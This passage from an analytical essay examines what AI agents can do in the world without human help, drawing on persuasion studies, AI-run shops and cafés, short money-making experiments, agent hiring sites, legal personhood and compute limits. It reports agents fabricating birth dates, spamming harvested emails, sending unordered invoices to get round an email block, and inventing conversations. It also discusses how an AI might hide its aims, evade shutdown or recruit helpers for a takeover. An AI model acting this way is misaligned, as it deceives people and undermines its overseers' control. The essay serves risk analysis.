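Another experiment seems at first to contradict these results. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot for everyday use and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, some participants got a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Others kept the ordinary chatbot,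 and at the end some of these had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

The researchers treated one survey question as an imaginary referendum on paying everyone $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of hints shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no change. One open conversation shifted it by 21 points. On a finer scale that combined three questions, the hints had a detectable effect, about a tenth as large as the conversation's.

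The secretly instructed chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and only 60% of the people who used it ever saw it mention the subject. This was even though the researchers had picked a topic that comes up easily and later added economic news and suggested questions to bring it up more often.

The secret instructions had a tenth of the average effect of an open conversation, and the rarity of the hints explains only part of this gap. The instructions increased the share of people who met at least one of the intended arguments by 51 percentage points. If meeting a hint had moved those people as much as an open conversation did, the average effect would have been about half that of the open conversation. The hints that people did meet were therefore only about a fifth as strong.

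The hints had weak effects partly because they were short. The median conversation with hints had 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation, and those words appeared in the middle of a discussion about something else. Many hints also came weeks before the final survey, so their effects had time to fade. Among people whose conversations gave the AI an opening to mention basic income within a day of that survey, the estimated effect of a hint was about twice as large, though those people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

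The two studies are compatible, because Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much an AI can persuade someone who has agreed to a long discussion, while Velez and colleagues measured how rarely such a discussion starts on its own. More hints would have had a drawback, since even at this low rate people rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

How much this limits an AI depends on how many people it has to persuade. To swing an election, it would need long conversations with a large number of voters, most of whom would rather talk about something else. A fraudster can ignore everyone who does not reply and make money from the few who do. Someone looking for helpers can also rely on a few replies, as the Internet Research Agency did when it messaged its pages' followers and asked them to hold signs. But it had to attract those followers first, and none of the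 persuasion experiments tested that step, because the researchers recruited the audience.

### Time and opposition

By late 2026, AI had matched or beaten skilled people at persuading strangers by text, and had done better than trained amateurs at winning strangers' trust over a week. It was far behind specialists across the range of freelance work, and was unreliable at running even a simple business. There is therefore better evidence that AI has the abilities of a con artist than that it has those of an entrepreneur.

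These experiments are weakest as evidence that AI could keep a venture going for years. The longest lasted about three months, and it measured opinions rather than whether the AI could stick to a plan. A Vending-Bench run covered months of simulated time but took only five to ten real hours. Jia Tan worked on XZ Utils for more than two years, and Rui-Siang Lin ran Incognito Market for about as long after taking charge of it.

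The tests also had no enemies. Nobody tried to rob the vending machines, impersonate the wholesalers or trace the payments, and no platform closed the AI's accounts. Darknet operators had to deal with blackmailers, thieves and undercover police while running a business, and a single mistake could end it. An agent that makes good decisions 99% of the time will do well in most tests, but if any bad decision is fatal, it has about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred decisions.

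In all of these experiments, a researcher also decided what the AI should do. The freelance projects came with a brief, and the persuaders were given a position to argue. Nakamoto and whoever first thought of impersonating Quanta Computer had to decide for themselves what to do. Choosing a venture that will work may be the rarest ability involved, and it is hard to test because it can take years to find out whether a venture has worked.

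## AI agents acting in the world

Since 2024, several people and companies have given AI agents real money, customers or followers outside controlled tests. The results are harder to interpret than a test score because a person or company controlled each agent's money and often did part of its work.

### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal is an account on X that some people consider the first AI millionaire. According to CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, the researcher Andy Ayrey built it from Llama 70b, an openly available language model, and trained it further through conversations with a modified version of Claude Opus. He gave it limited autonomy to post. The account started in June 2024, and its posts about philosophy and a mock religion attracted AI enthusiasts and then cryptocurrency traders.

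That July, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen started talking with the account. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reports that the account asked him for its own processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for "AI tunings" and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security". Andreessen called the terms acceptable and sent $50,000 in bitcoin. The account also told him it planned to launch a token that only people who had interacted with it enough could buy. Users then began interacting with the account, hoping to qualify, according to The Defiant.

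A different token, GOAT, made the headlines. It is a memecoin, a cryptocurrency that people buy as a joke or hoping that others will want it later. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) recount in *Truth Terminal* that an anonymous developer created it in October 2024. Truth Terminal endorsed it, and within days all the GOAT in existence was worth $225 million at the latest price. IQ.wiki reports that the total later passed $400 million, and that Truth Terminal's holdings, including 1.93 million GOAT, rose to more than $832,000. That was about 0.2% of the coin's market value, so nearly all the paper wealth belonged to other people.

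The Daily Dot reported that memecoin traders had donated the money in Truth Terminal's wallet, then worth nearly half a million dollars, in addition to Andreessen's grant.

Ayrey controlled both the account and the wallet, which he said he managed himself and would transfer to a legal entity. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* adds that he could change the AI's code or shut it down at any time, and that he admitted it often relied on human discretion. Protos concludes that Andreessen had really invested in a human. That is legally right, but Andreessen would probably not have sent Ayrey $50,000 if Ayrey had made the same requests under his own name. The AI character attracted the money, though outsiders cannot tell how much of the character was Ayrey's work.

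Chef Nomi launched his own token and could sell his share whenever he liked, whereas Truth Terminal needed Ayrey or some other person to do either. It was more like Q, whose readers also acted on a string of odd posts in ways the writer may not have planned. Unlike Q and Chef Nomi, Truth Terminal told its followers that it was an AI, and that was the attraction. This is evidence that people will give money to a machine, but some of the appeal was novelty, and later AI accounts that ask for bitcoin would presumably receive less.

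The figures also come from the first weeks of a rally, and, as with Nakamoto's coins, nobody could have sold such a large holding at the latest price.

### A shop in an office

Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company that developed Vending-Bench, opened a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. It had a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. An agent called Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers through the office chat program. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop and, without telling Claudius, acted as its wholesaler, so customers had the best opportunity to take advantage of the agent.

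Anthropic reports that the shop lost money. Employees talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a cube of tungsten, a metal that had become an office craze. Claudius also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a time told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

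On March 31, 2025, Claudius invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning, it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When Anthropic employees objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to the company's security staff. Anthropic does not know why this happened. An AI trying to pass as a human supplier or employee could easily expose itself by promising to appear in person.

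The shop did much better in its second phase, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes. Claudius now ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It could see what it had paid for each item, keep records of customers and collect payment before ordering. The shop also opened branches in New York and London, and it now rarely ended a week at a loss.

One of the most useful changes was a procedure that required Claudius to look up the real price and delivery date before quoting either. Prices rose and waiting times got longer, but its quotes became more realistic.

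Adding an AI manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, helped less. Cash set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. Cash and Claudius sometimes spent whole nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic notes that the two agents shared many blind spots because they ran on the same model. Copies of one AI may therefore not reliably catch each other's mistakes.

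Claudius remained easy to fool. Claudius and Cash were ready to agree on a price for a large quantity of onions for delivery months later, until an employee told them that an American law from 1958 bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that person a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Another employee convinced it, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on the chief executive's name, and it then announced that a member of staff had been elected to run the business.

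Anthropic's staff eventually tired of such tricks, so the company let Wall Street Journal reporters try. The reporters persuaded the machine to give away all its stock, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). So the shop's profits had depended partly on customers no longer trying to exploit it.

AI outperformed skilled people in the persuasion experiments, but those experiments measured only how well it could change people's minds. Claudius shows that an AI can also be too easy to persuade. Anthropic suspects the cause is training that makes the model try to help whoever it is talking to. If so, different training might fix the problem, and an AI that did not try to help its customers might never have had it.

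The shop also relied on people for more than physical work. Claudius had no way to pay suppliers in the second phase, so a human checked every purchase. Anthropic's staff had to step in when several of the agents' dealings with customers went wrong. The experiment is good evidence that an AI can source goods and set sensible prices, but some of the credit for the profits belongs to the people who prevented its worst mistakes.

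### A store and a café

Andon Labs next tried larger businesses in which, it says, no human makes the decisions. According to Fortune (2026), a lead agent acts as chief executive and directs other agents that handle purchasing, deliveries and messages to customers. People do the physical work.

The first, Andon Market, opened in San Francisco in April 2026. Andon Labs' founders signed a three-year lease and gave Luna, an agent based on Claude, a company credit card and $100,000. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reported that Luna chose products, set prices and dealt with suppliers, while human attendants greeted customers and restocked the shelves. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) found the store selling tote bags, games and books about AI.

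By September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000. An SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot found the shop empty on a sunny weekday and wrote that its revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. To buy a can of Olipop soda, the reporter had to ask Luna through a telephone receiver, and Luna replied that the shop did not sell lollipops.

It is unclear how much control Luna had. The reporter wrote that people still had to approve its decisions. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store himself and the AI had a checklist. A clerk sometimes ignored Luna's instructions to check something in the back room because he did not want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna repeatedly told staff to remove an electrical cover built into the floor, which it had mistaken for a loose coaster.

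In August Luna decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten its own policy on lateness. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna repeatedly warned the worker before recommending the dismissal, and that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. Headlines about an AI firing someone therefore exaggerate its authority.

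The second business, a café in Stockholm, opened in mid-April 2026 under Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, describes how Mona arranged the electricity and internet connection, advertised for staff, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Most of this is paperwork a person could do remotely, and Mona did it well.

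Mona did worse at running the café. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins, and sometimes failed to order bread in time, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, adds that Mona bought 120 eggs although the café had no stove. It then suggested cooking them in an oven, where they would probably have exploded. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed such purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

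Andon Labs blamed the repeated orders on the limited amount of text the model could process at once. When the record of an old order dropped out of that text, it no longer affected Mona's decisions. A proper stock list should fix this, as better records helped Claudius.

In its first weeks, the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Andon Labs hoped that set-up costs explained the loss, but *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café was still unprofitable in November. Most days it had fewer than ten purchases, and on many days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

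Running a shop is a hard way for an AI to earn money because a shop needs staff, walk-in customers and money for rent. People who got rich using only the internet mostly sold things customers could use without going anywhere. The store and café are better evidence of how well an AI can deal with landlords, officials and employees when a company signs the paperwork.

### Three days to make money

Two experiments in 2026 let agents choose their own online businesses. In the first, Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models a computer, a bank account containing $300, an email address and a way to take card payments, and told them to make as much money as they could in 72 hours. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that they earned nothing except $5 that xAI's Grok 4.5 paid itself. Together they spent about $360 of the starting money, and running the models cost another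 $2,800.

The agents' businesses had only 11 genuine visitors in total. Almost every agent chose to pause for most of the 72 hours, and Meta's Muse paused for more than 40 hours in a row.

Other agents pursued customers too aggressively. Grok offered to rewrite job seekers' CVs and collected about 780 email addresses from discussions where people were looking for work. One recipient complained publicly of getting about three emails a day. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 set up a service that checked software projects for problems, and sent free reports to their owners. When its email providers blocked it for sending too much, it began sending invoices instead, because the payment company Stripe would email those to the customer. It sent 50 invoices, for $49 to $599 each and $12,350 in total, to people who had not ordered anything. Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and cancelled all the invoices.

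Evaldas Rimasauskas also sent invoices for goods that nobody had ordered from his company, but as part of a planned deception. According to its records, Qwen considered whether sending an uninvited invoice was too aggressive and decided that it was a legitimate sales action. Both the idea and the poor judgement were Qwen's own. Bottleneck Labs provided the bank account and payment service that made the invoices look credible, and would also have been accountable for them.

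The second experiment, which Andon Labs published on December 5, 2026, used the strongest public models and stricter rules. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes the set-up. Each of three models started five businesses, with $1,000, a US bank account and a debit card for each. The agents could not contact strangers uninvited, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to sell something that customers could not get by asking a chatbot. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists a loss for every business:

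| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $311 |

The losses do not include the cost of running the models. Astra came first because it spent little, including only $65 per business on advertising. A model that did nothing would have beaten it, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model was best at business.

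Fable was the only one that sold steadily. Most of its revenue came from printed funeral programmes and from reports that builders need for energy permits. Its revenue and losses imply that it spent about $1,710, or $156 for each sale, while the average sale brought in $63. All its customers came through Google advertisements, and 1.7% of the people who clicked bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business. At 4%, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales and $1,640. Fable would then have lost about $70 across its five businesses, assuming the extra orders cost nothing to fill. This supports Andon Labs' view that the models are getting close to running a profitable business, at least before computing costs.

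The experiment had no human competitors, and most people would also fail to make a profit in their first 77 hours. Fifteen failures are also weak evidence about the odds of success. Among darknet sellers, 12% sold more than $10,000 worth of goods. If each business had the same chance of doing well, independently of the others, all 15 would still fail about 15% of the time. Their chances probably weren't independent, which would make 15 failures more likely. Judging by the names Santa Picked Up, Jolly Take and Hearthwish, agents based on all three models had the idea of selling to Christmas shoppers.

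AI agents had done better in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the leading model finished a simulated year with more than $15,000 on average. The real businesses had to find their own customers, which the simulation provides from the start.

The models also responded differently to forms that asked who they were. Fable refused to enter a false birth date, which it called "a false statement about identity". Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business, and asked for human help 21 times. Neon twice made up a birth date and carried on. Fable and Astra were held back by what they were willing to do. The Internet Research Agency and the North Korean IT workers routinely lied on such forms, and an AI trying to gain power presumably would too. The honest models' results may therefore understate what an equally capable dishonest model could do, although a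 false birth date would not pass a check that required a passport.

None of these agents earned and kept substantial money without a human owner. Truth Terminal had the most money, but the money was a gift, held in a wallet that Ayrey controlled. Fable had more genuine customers than the others, but it lost money and used accounts that Andon Labs had provided.

### Hiring people

RentAHuman, a website that opened in early 2026, lets AI agents hire people to do physical work for them. People list their skills and location, an agent searches the listings and assigns a task, and the person receives cryptocurrency when the task is done. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reports the founder's claim that the site had 10,000 users within 48 hours.

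That figure counts people who signed up, which is free and may only show curiosity. The advertised tasks are a little more informative. An AI called Symbient offered $100 to anyone who would stand in a crowded place with a sign saying an AI had paid them to. A group of AIs offered $5 for photographs of things an AI might find fascinating or confusing. Another advertisement asked for someone to collect a registered package from a post office. But these advertisements do not show that anyone did the jobs and got paid, or that the agents came up with the tasks without their owners. The Decoder thought the site was probably a gimmick.

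The package is the most interesting of these tasks because Christina Chapman's work for the North Koreans also began with receiving parcels. The sign closely resembles the one the Internet Research Agency got an American to hold outside the White House.

Andon Labs' businesses provide firmer evidence that people will work for an AI. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. People accepted and turned up for work. But they were also relying on Andon Labs, which backed the jobs and had built in protections for the workers. Someone who took a job from an agent with no company behind it would have nobody to sue for unpaid wages.

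Qwen made a much smaller deal while trying to sell its software checks. It offered a developer a free check in return for a public recommendation, and he posted one on X, saying he had found the service useful. This is a clear case of an agent coming up with a task, finding a stranger to do it and giving its own work in exchange, although the stranger risked almost nothing.

### Crowds and unplanned effects

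AI has also brought groups of people together. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* mentions language models that planned an interactive storytelling event and invited people to it, and another that caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. The storytelling event is the better precedent for an AI pursuing a goal, because those models were trying to organise it. The parade shows that false information can draw a crowd without any plan or persuasion, because the people who came already wanted to see a parade and only needed a time and place.

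A deliberate liar could do the same, but getting people to a street is much easier than getting them to do something useful there. The parade had no local coordinator, unlike the Internet Research Agency's rallies, and the crowd presumably went home.

The users who campaigned to bring back ChatGPT-4o were attached more strongly, and to one particular AI. An AI that asked such users for help might get more of it and might be able to choose what kind. But OpenAI had already brought those users to ChatGPT, and they were defending a service they used regularly. An unknown agent would first have to find such an audience. The agents in Bottleneck Labs' experiment sent nearly 2,800 emails in 72 hours and failed to find one.

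## How an AI's position differs from a remote human's

Bottleneck Labs and Andon Labs gave their agents bank accounts before the experiments began. People who make money online can usually open their own. They also have somewhere to live, perhaps some savings, and a body they can use when an online arrangement breaks down. An AI has none of these, but it has advantages no person has, such as being able to run many copies of itself. The comparison in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* between an AI on the internet and a remote worker therefore understates both the disadvantages and the advantages of being an AI.

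### Names and companies

American law does not recognise AI systems as legal persons, so an AI cannot own property or make a contract for itself. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), a commentary that opposes making this permanent, reports that lawmakers in 12 states have introduced bills since 2022 to rule out legal status for AI. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed such laws, which change little for now because AI already had no legal rights. A bill in the Missouri House of Representatives would also stop an AI from owning financial accounts or serving as a company's manager.

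A company can own property in its own name, so an AI that ran one could control property without owning it. The four state laws leave open whether an AI may run a company. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) cites a 2023 paper in *Science* that argued nothing in several states' law clearly prevents an AI from running one. Starting a company looks harder. Government Technology reports that Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, told a state commission that people probably couldn't use an AI agent to form a limited liability company, because of the "human touches" in the state's rules.

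Delaware may nevertheless allow AI-run companies as an experiment. Patibanda-Sanchez drew up the proposal with John Nay, who co-wrote the Science paper. Nay's firm, Norm Ai, leads the state's partnership with industry on the project. Their article in Fortune (2026) describes a company that could own property, take on debts and go to court in its own name while an AI agent managed its daily affairs.

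The draft bill, Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would require an existing organisation to back every AI-run company. The organisation would have to show that both it and the AI company had enough capital, name a human contact, disclose its key staff's criminal convictions and swear that it could terminate the agent. The trial would last 30 months. Quinn (2026) reported in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that nobody had introduced the bill as of mid-November. Even if it passes, the AI will be a manager that its employer can switch off.

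An AI has no legal name, which removes one route to arrest. But if it wanted a hotel like Alexandre Cazes's, it would have to put the hotel in the name of a person or firm. If that owner decided to keep the hotel, the AI could not sue.

### Working in a user's accounts

An AI agent does not need to pass an identity check if it works in an account that a person has already opened. OpenAI's Dots, personal agents launched in September 2026, work this way. They can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). They can also sign in to websites through a password manager, but purchases within ChatGPT need the user's approval (Ortiz 2026, *Dots opens up*). In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot finds that a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper,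 and starts a refund request once the user agrees.

This solves much of the access problem for an AI working for its user. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an agent that hires people online also needs a user's card details or login. An AI with aims of its own would have to hide them from the account's owner, who can read the bank statement. Ortiz reports that a new screen also lets users watch, stop or redirect what their Dots are doing in the background.

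In one respect, personal agents have more access than any remote human had. Rui-Siang Lin had one identity to use, while a popular model works for a huge number of people at once. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Grok Bot, a rival of Dots, had 800,000 paying users a week by November 2026. If hundreds of thousands of them connected their email and bank accounts, copies of one model would have access to all of those accounts. But the copies would all run on one company's service, and that company could stop them all after a single bad report.

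### Running costs and shutdown

A person whose business earns nothing can live cheaply and keep trying, but an AI can't do any work, even planning its next attempt, unless somebody pays for the computing. This is a serious constraint even for large companies. Elon Musk called Grok Bot's costs "unsustainably high relative to revenue" and suggested that the company was rationing its computing power, so that users reached their limits sooner (Forlini 2026, *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'*). An OpenAI executive told the same reporter that Dots were "on the compute heavy side", partly because each has its own cloud computer.

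Costs are falling quickly, though. Dots first required a $100-a-month subscription, but since December 2 they have been available for $20. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. A similar reduction would have cut the computing bill in Bottleneck Labs' experiment from $2,800 to $400, which is still a lot given that none of the seven businesses made a genuine sale.

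An AI that wanted to run thousands of copies of itself would also have to compete for computing power with the companies that build AI. Anthropic's filing for its share sale lists $895.4 billion in purchase agreements, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and still names a shortage of computing power as a major risk.

The owner of the hardware can also switch the AI off. A person banned from a website loses an account but keeps their skills, memories and contacts, and can start again elsewhere. An AI that loses its provider can't do anything until somebody runs it again. Open models, such as the one Truth Terminal ran on, can be downloaded by anyone, which removes the dependence on a particular developer. The AI still needs a computer, though, and the computer's owner will expect to be paid.

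### When something needs doing in person

A human trader can visit a supplier who stops answering emails, but an AI has to find someone else to go. The best evidence of how easy this is comes from RentAHuman, a website where AI agents hire people. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 public listings on one day in February 2026, two weeks after the site's launch.

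People were eager for the work. The median listing offered $25 per worker and had 29 applications, and by early December RentAHuman advertised more than 787,000 profiles. Much less is known about whether the jobs got done. Requesters had marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of these had no worker recorded. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page for a small job and sent in proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid.

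The site's tasks were also less physical, and its listings less automated, than its name implies. People could do about 92% of the tasks from home. Only a third of the listings came through the channels meant for software, and even these may have had a person behind them. Semafor relays a clearer example from WIRED, in which an agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was low and paid someone to deliver more. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) advises against generalising from the marketplace figures until researchers have repeated the study on other sites and over a longer period.

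An AI can therefore find plenty of people willing to run a legal errand if it has a way to pay them. It is in a weaker position than a remote human when the errand goes wrong. The Internet Research Agency (IRA) could send its own employees to the United States, but an AI that doubts its first helper can only hire another.

### Memory and defences

Many of the human ventures depended on one person remembering what they had promised. Nakamoto corresponded with other developers for more than two years, whereas Luna, the agent in charge of Andon Market, forgot its own lateness policy within months. Written records help, as they did for Claudius, Anthropic's AI shopkeeper, but they can also expose anyone with something to hide. Ulbricht's journal and saved chats helped to convict him, and an AI that can't work without notes would always have a similar record.

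People have begun to design defences with AI agents in mind, including the approval step for purchases and the activity log that Delaware would require. Other defences that would be easy to build did not exist in early 2026. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules for spotting abusive job listings, such as those for fraudulent accounts. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, with one false alarm, but RentAHuman was not using anything like them. The researchers wrote the rules after classifying those same listings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* says that a filter also has to recognise a harmful plan whose separate steps look harmless.

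A human newcomer also faces most of these defences. An AI has extra difficulty mainly with checks that require a living person, and for now its user can complete many of those for it.

### Speed, skills and copies

AI can write much faster than a person, which gave it much of its advantage over champion debaters. Speed helps less in business, where much of the time is spent waiting for other people. Faster typing would not have made Lasse Collin trust Jia Tan much sooner. Working day and night also matters less when there is nothing useful to do, and most of the agents in Bottleneck Labs' experiment were paused for most of their 72 hours.

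A single model can work in more languages and professions than any person. The Internet Research Agency needed managers to check whether its staff sounded American, and an AI could do without those managers. However, anyone with a subscription can use the same skills, so they give an AI an advantage over a person working alone but little advantage over a person with an AI assistant.

The ability to copy itself is the advantage of an AI that a remote human is least able to match. Once an AI has learned to run one profitable business, it can start another without training anybody. The simplest limit is the number of customers. Suppose that printing funeral programmes yields a total profit of $1,000 a month before computing costs, however many sellers share it, and that each copy of the AI costs $50 a month to run. One copy would make $950. Ten copies would make $500 between them, and twenty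 would make nothing. To keep growing, the copies would have to find different things to sell. That may be hard, because agents based on three different models all had the idea of selling to Christmas shoppers.

An AI's copies can also fail together. *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) summarises a paper on who should pay when AI-run companies cause harm. According to the paper, if many of these companies use one model, a single defect can make them all cause harm at once. An insurer could not then expect its other clients to have an average year when one has a bad year. An AI that owned a hundred businesses run by its own copies would have the same problem.

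The similarity between copies of an AI would also help investigators. If the copies shared a recognisable habit, like the quirk that marked Patoshi's bitcoin blocks, investigators who found one copy could use it to find the rest. A hundred human fraudsters who had never met would be harder to find this way, although Christina Chapman's notes show that people who share a helper can also be exposed together.

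### Without fear of prison

An AI can't go to prison, so it might attempt things that would frighten a person. This would give it little advantage over Ulbricht, Cazes or Lin, who went ahead despite the risk. It would have a greater advantage over capable people who were too afraid to start, but nobody knows how many there are.

An AI's human helpers would still fear punishment. Chapman went to prison for work that an AI employee would also need somebody to do, and each such prison sentence gives the next helper a reason to refuse or to ask for more money. An AI that nobody can punish is also a worse business partner, because the other side has no remedy if it cheats. It could offer a deposit instead, as AlphaBay's sellers did, but only if it already had the money.

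AI Frontiers describes a proposal by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein to let advanced AI systems own property and make contracts, so that the law can hold them accountable. An AI with goals needs money and computing power to pursue them, so it would have something to lose if a court could take these away. AI Frontiers acknowledges that the same rights might help a rogue AI accumulate wealth and power. Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre also fear losing control of AI, and argue in *The Rights Monster* that personhood for today's leading AI systems would be "both unjustified and disastrous".

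Reputation might encourage AI agents to behave well without any new rights. In an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents* (2026), Wulf Kaal argues that an agent with a good record may behave well to keep it. It may even accept a temporary shutdown if it gets its record back afterwards, although the prospect of an indefinite shutdown could have the opposite effect.

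These ideas all require the authorities to know which AI they are dealing with. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, reports two researchers' warning that an AI-run company could escape accountability by cloning itself. A fine or a ruined reputation means little to an AI if a copy can carry on under another name. But the copy would start without the original's customers and good reviews, so an AI that had spent years earning them would lose more by switching to a copy than one that had just begun.

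### Four precedents compared

The table applies these differences to four of the human cases and covers only access. "Fully" means an AI could get everything the venture needed from outside the computer, not that the venture would succeed today.

| Precedent | Abilities used | Offline inputs | Lawful or common equivalent for an AI in late 2026 | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satoshi Nakamoto | Cryptography, programming, explaining a new idea | A computer, electricity and an internet connection | Rented computing that a user or firm pays for | Fully |
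| Ross Ulbricht | Programming, managing staff by message | A first crop to sell, a friend who helped, sellers to post the drugs | Servers and sellers for a lawful market, through a firm; none for drugs | Partly |
| North Korean IT workers | Programming, passing for an American colleague | Other people's identities, American addresses, a government's support | None for holding a job, though a firm can openly sell an AI's work | Not |
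| Internet Research Agency | Writing as Americans, recruiting by message | A sponsor, an office, Americans' identity details, people to attend rallies | Writing and hired help; accounts and payments only through a person or firm | Partly |

The IRA's row shows why "partly" is a common answer. An AI could replace most of the IRA's writers, but the IRA also needed Americans to do things in public, such as holding a sign outside the White House. That kind of help is now an ordinary service, and RentAHuman's home page invites customers to put a sign on a busy corner.

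Money is a harder problem for an AI. The IRA opened accounts with real Americans' details, which an AI could not lawfully do. A campaign group could connect its own accounts to an AI and have it do everything else, but the group would then be responsible and could stop the campaign. Followers would also be hard to gain. The IRA built its following over a long period, on pages that Facebook had not yet learned to look for, and a new network would face closer scrutiny.

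The verdict on the North Korean workers is the most debatable. Stolen identities and paid helpers are available on black markets, and someone who counted those markets as commonly available would change "not" to "partly". Even then, the AI would lack a government's help.

### How many people an AI still needs

An AI relies on people to keep its computers running, and informed people disagree about how long that will last. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate when AI will become "self-sufficient", meaning that AI systems could maintain their power plants, mines and chip factories and keep growing in number even if every human died.

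Ajeya Cotra, who now works at the AI research organisation METR, thinks this is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about robots. Cotra thinks humanoid robots are not very useful yet mainly because their control software is poor, so better AI would make them useful. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too. Robot hands lack the touch and precision of human hands, and a robot that needs a repair every week can't replace a human body that lasts for decades. He recalls a visit in about 2020 to a company whose delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels, already seemed to work well. Six years later the company had grown a lot, but its robots were still not everywhere.

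A cleaning service in San Francisco offers a little evidence for Cotra's side. It sends humanoid robots to homes for $30 an hour, and a person steers each one from a central location with help from AI (Maxam, 2026, *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*). If the robots can clean a kitchen when a human is in control, their bodies are good enough for some useful work. But the service is a pilot with selected customers, so it can't show how often the robots break down, which is Lee's main concern.

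Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this kind of work, because chips are in such demand. She also expects AI to get better at learning an unfamiliar job by trial and error.

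Cotra and Lee disagree less about the present. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee does not object. Cotra can imagine this falling to thousands, with millions of robots doing the rest. Lee thinks that automation usually leaves a person to do the last 1% of a job, and that this remaining work is spread all over the world, so an AI that needs ore from a mine in Chile needs somebody at that mine. He accepts that an AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them, though he hopes people would not put up with it.

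Cotra wants researchers to work out and track how many people an AI would need, because the number affects how it could take over. Once a few hundred or a few thousand people are enough, an AI could rely on those it had bribed, threatened or won over. In the human precedents, people recruited at roughly that scale at most. AlphaBay had a staff of eight to ten, and the IRA's list of American contacts had just over 100 names. Nobody working only remotely has recruited anything like the workforce that keeps the world's power stations and chip factories running.

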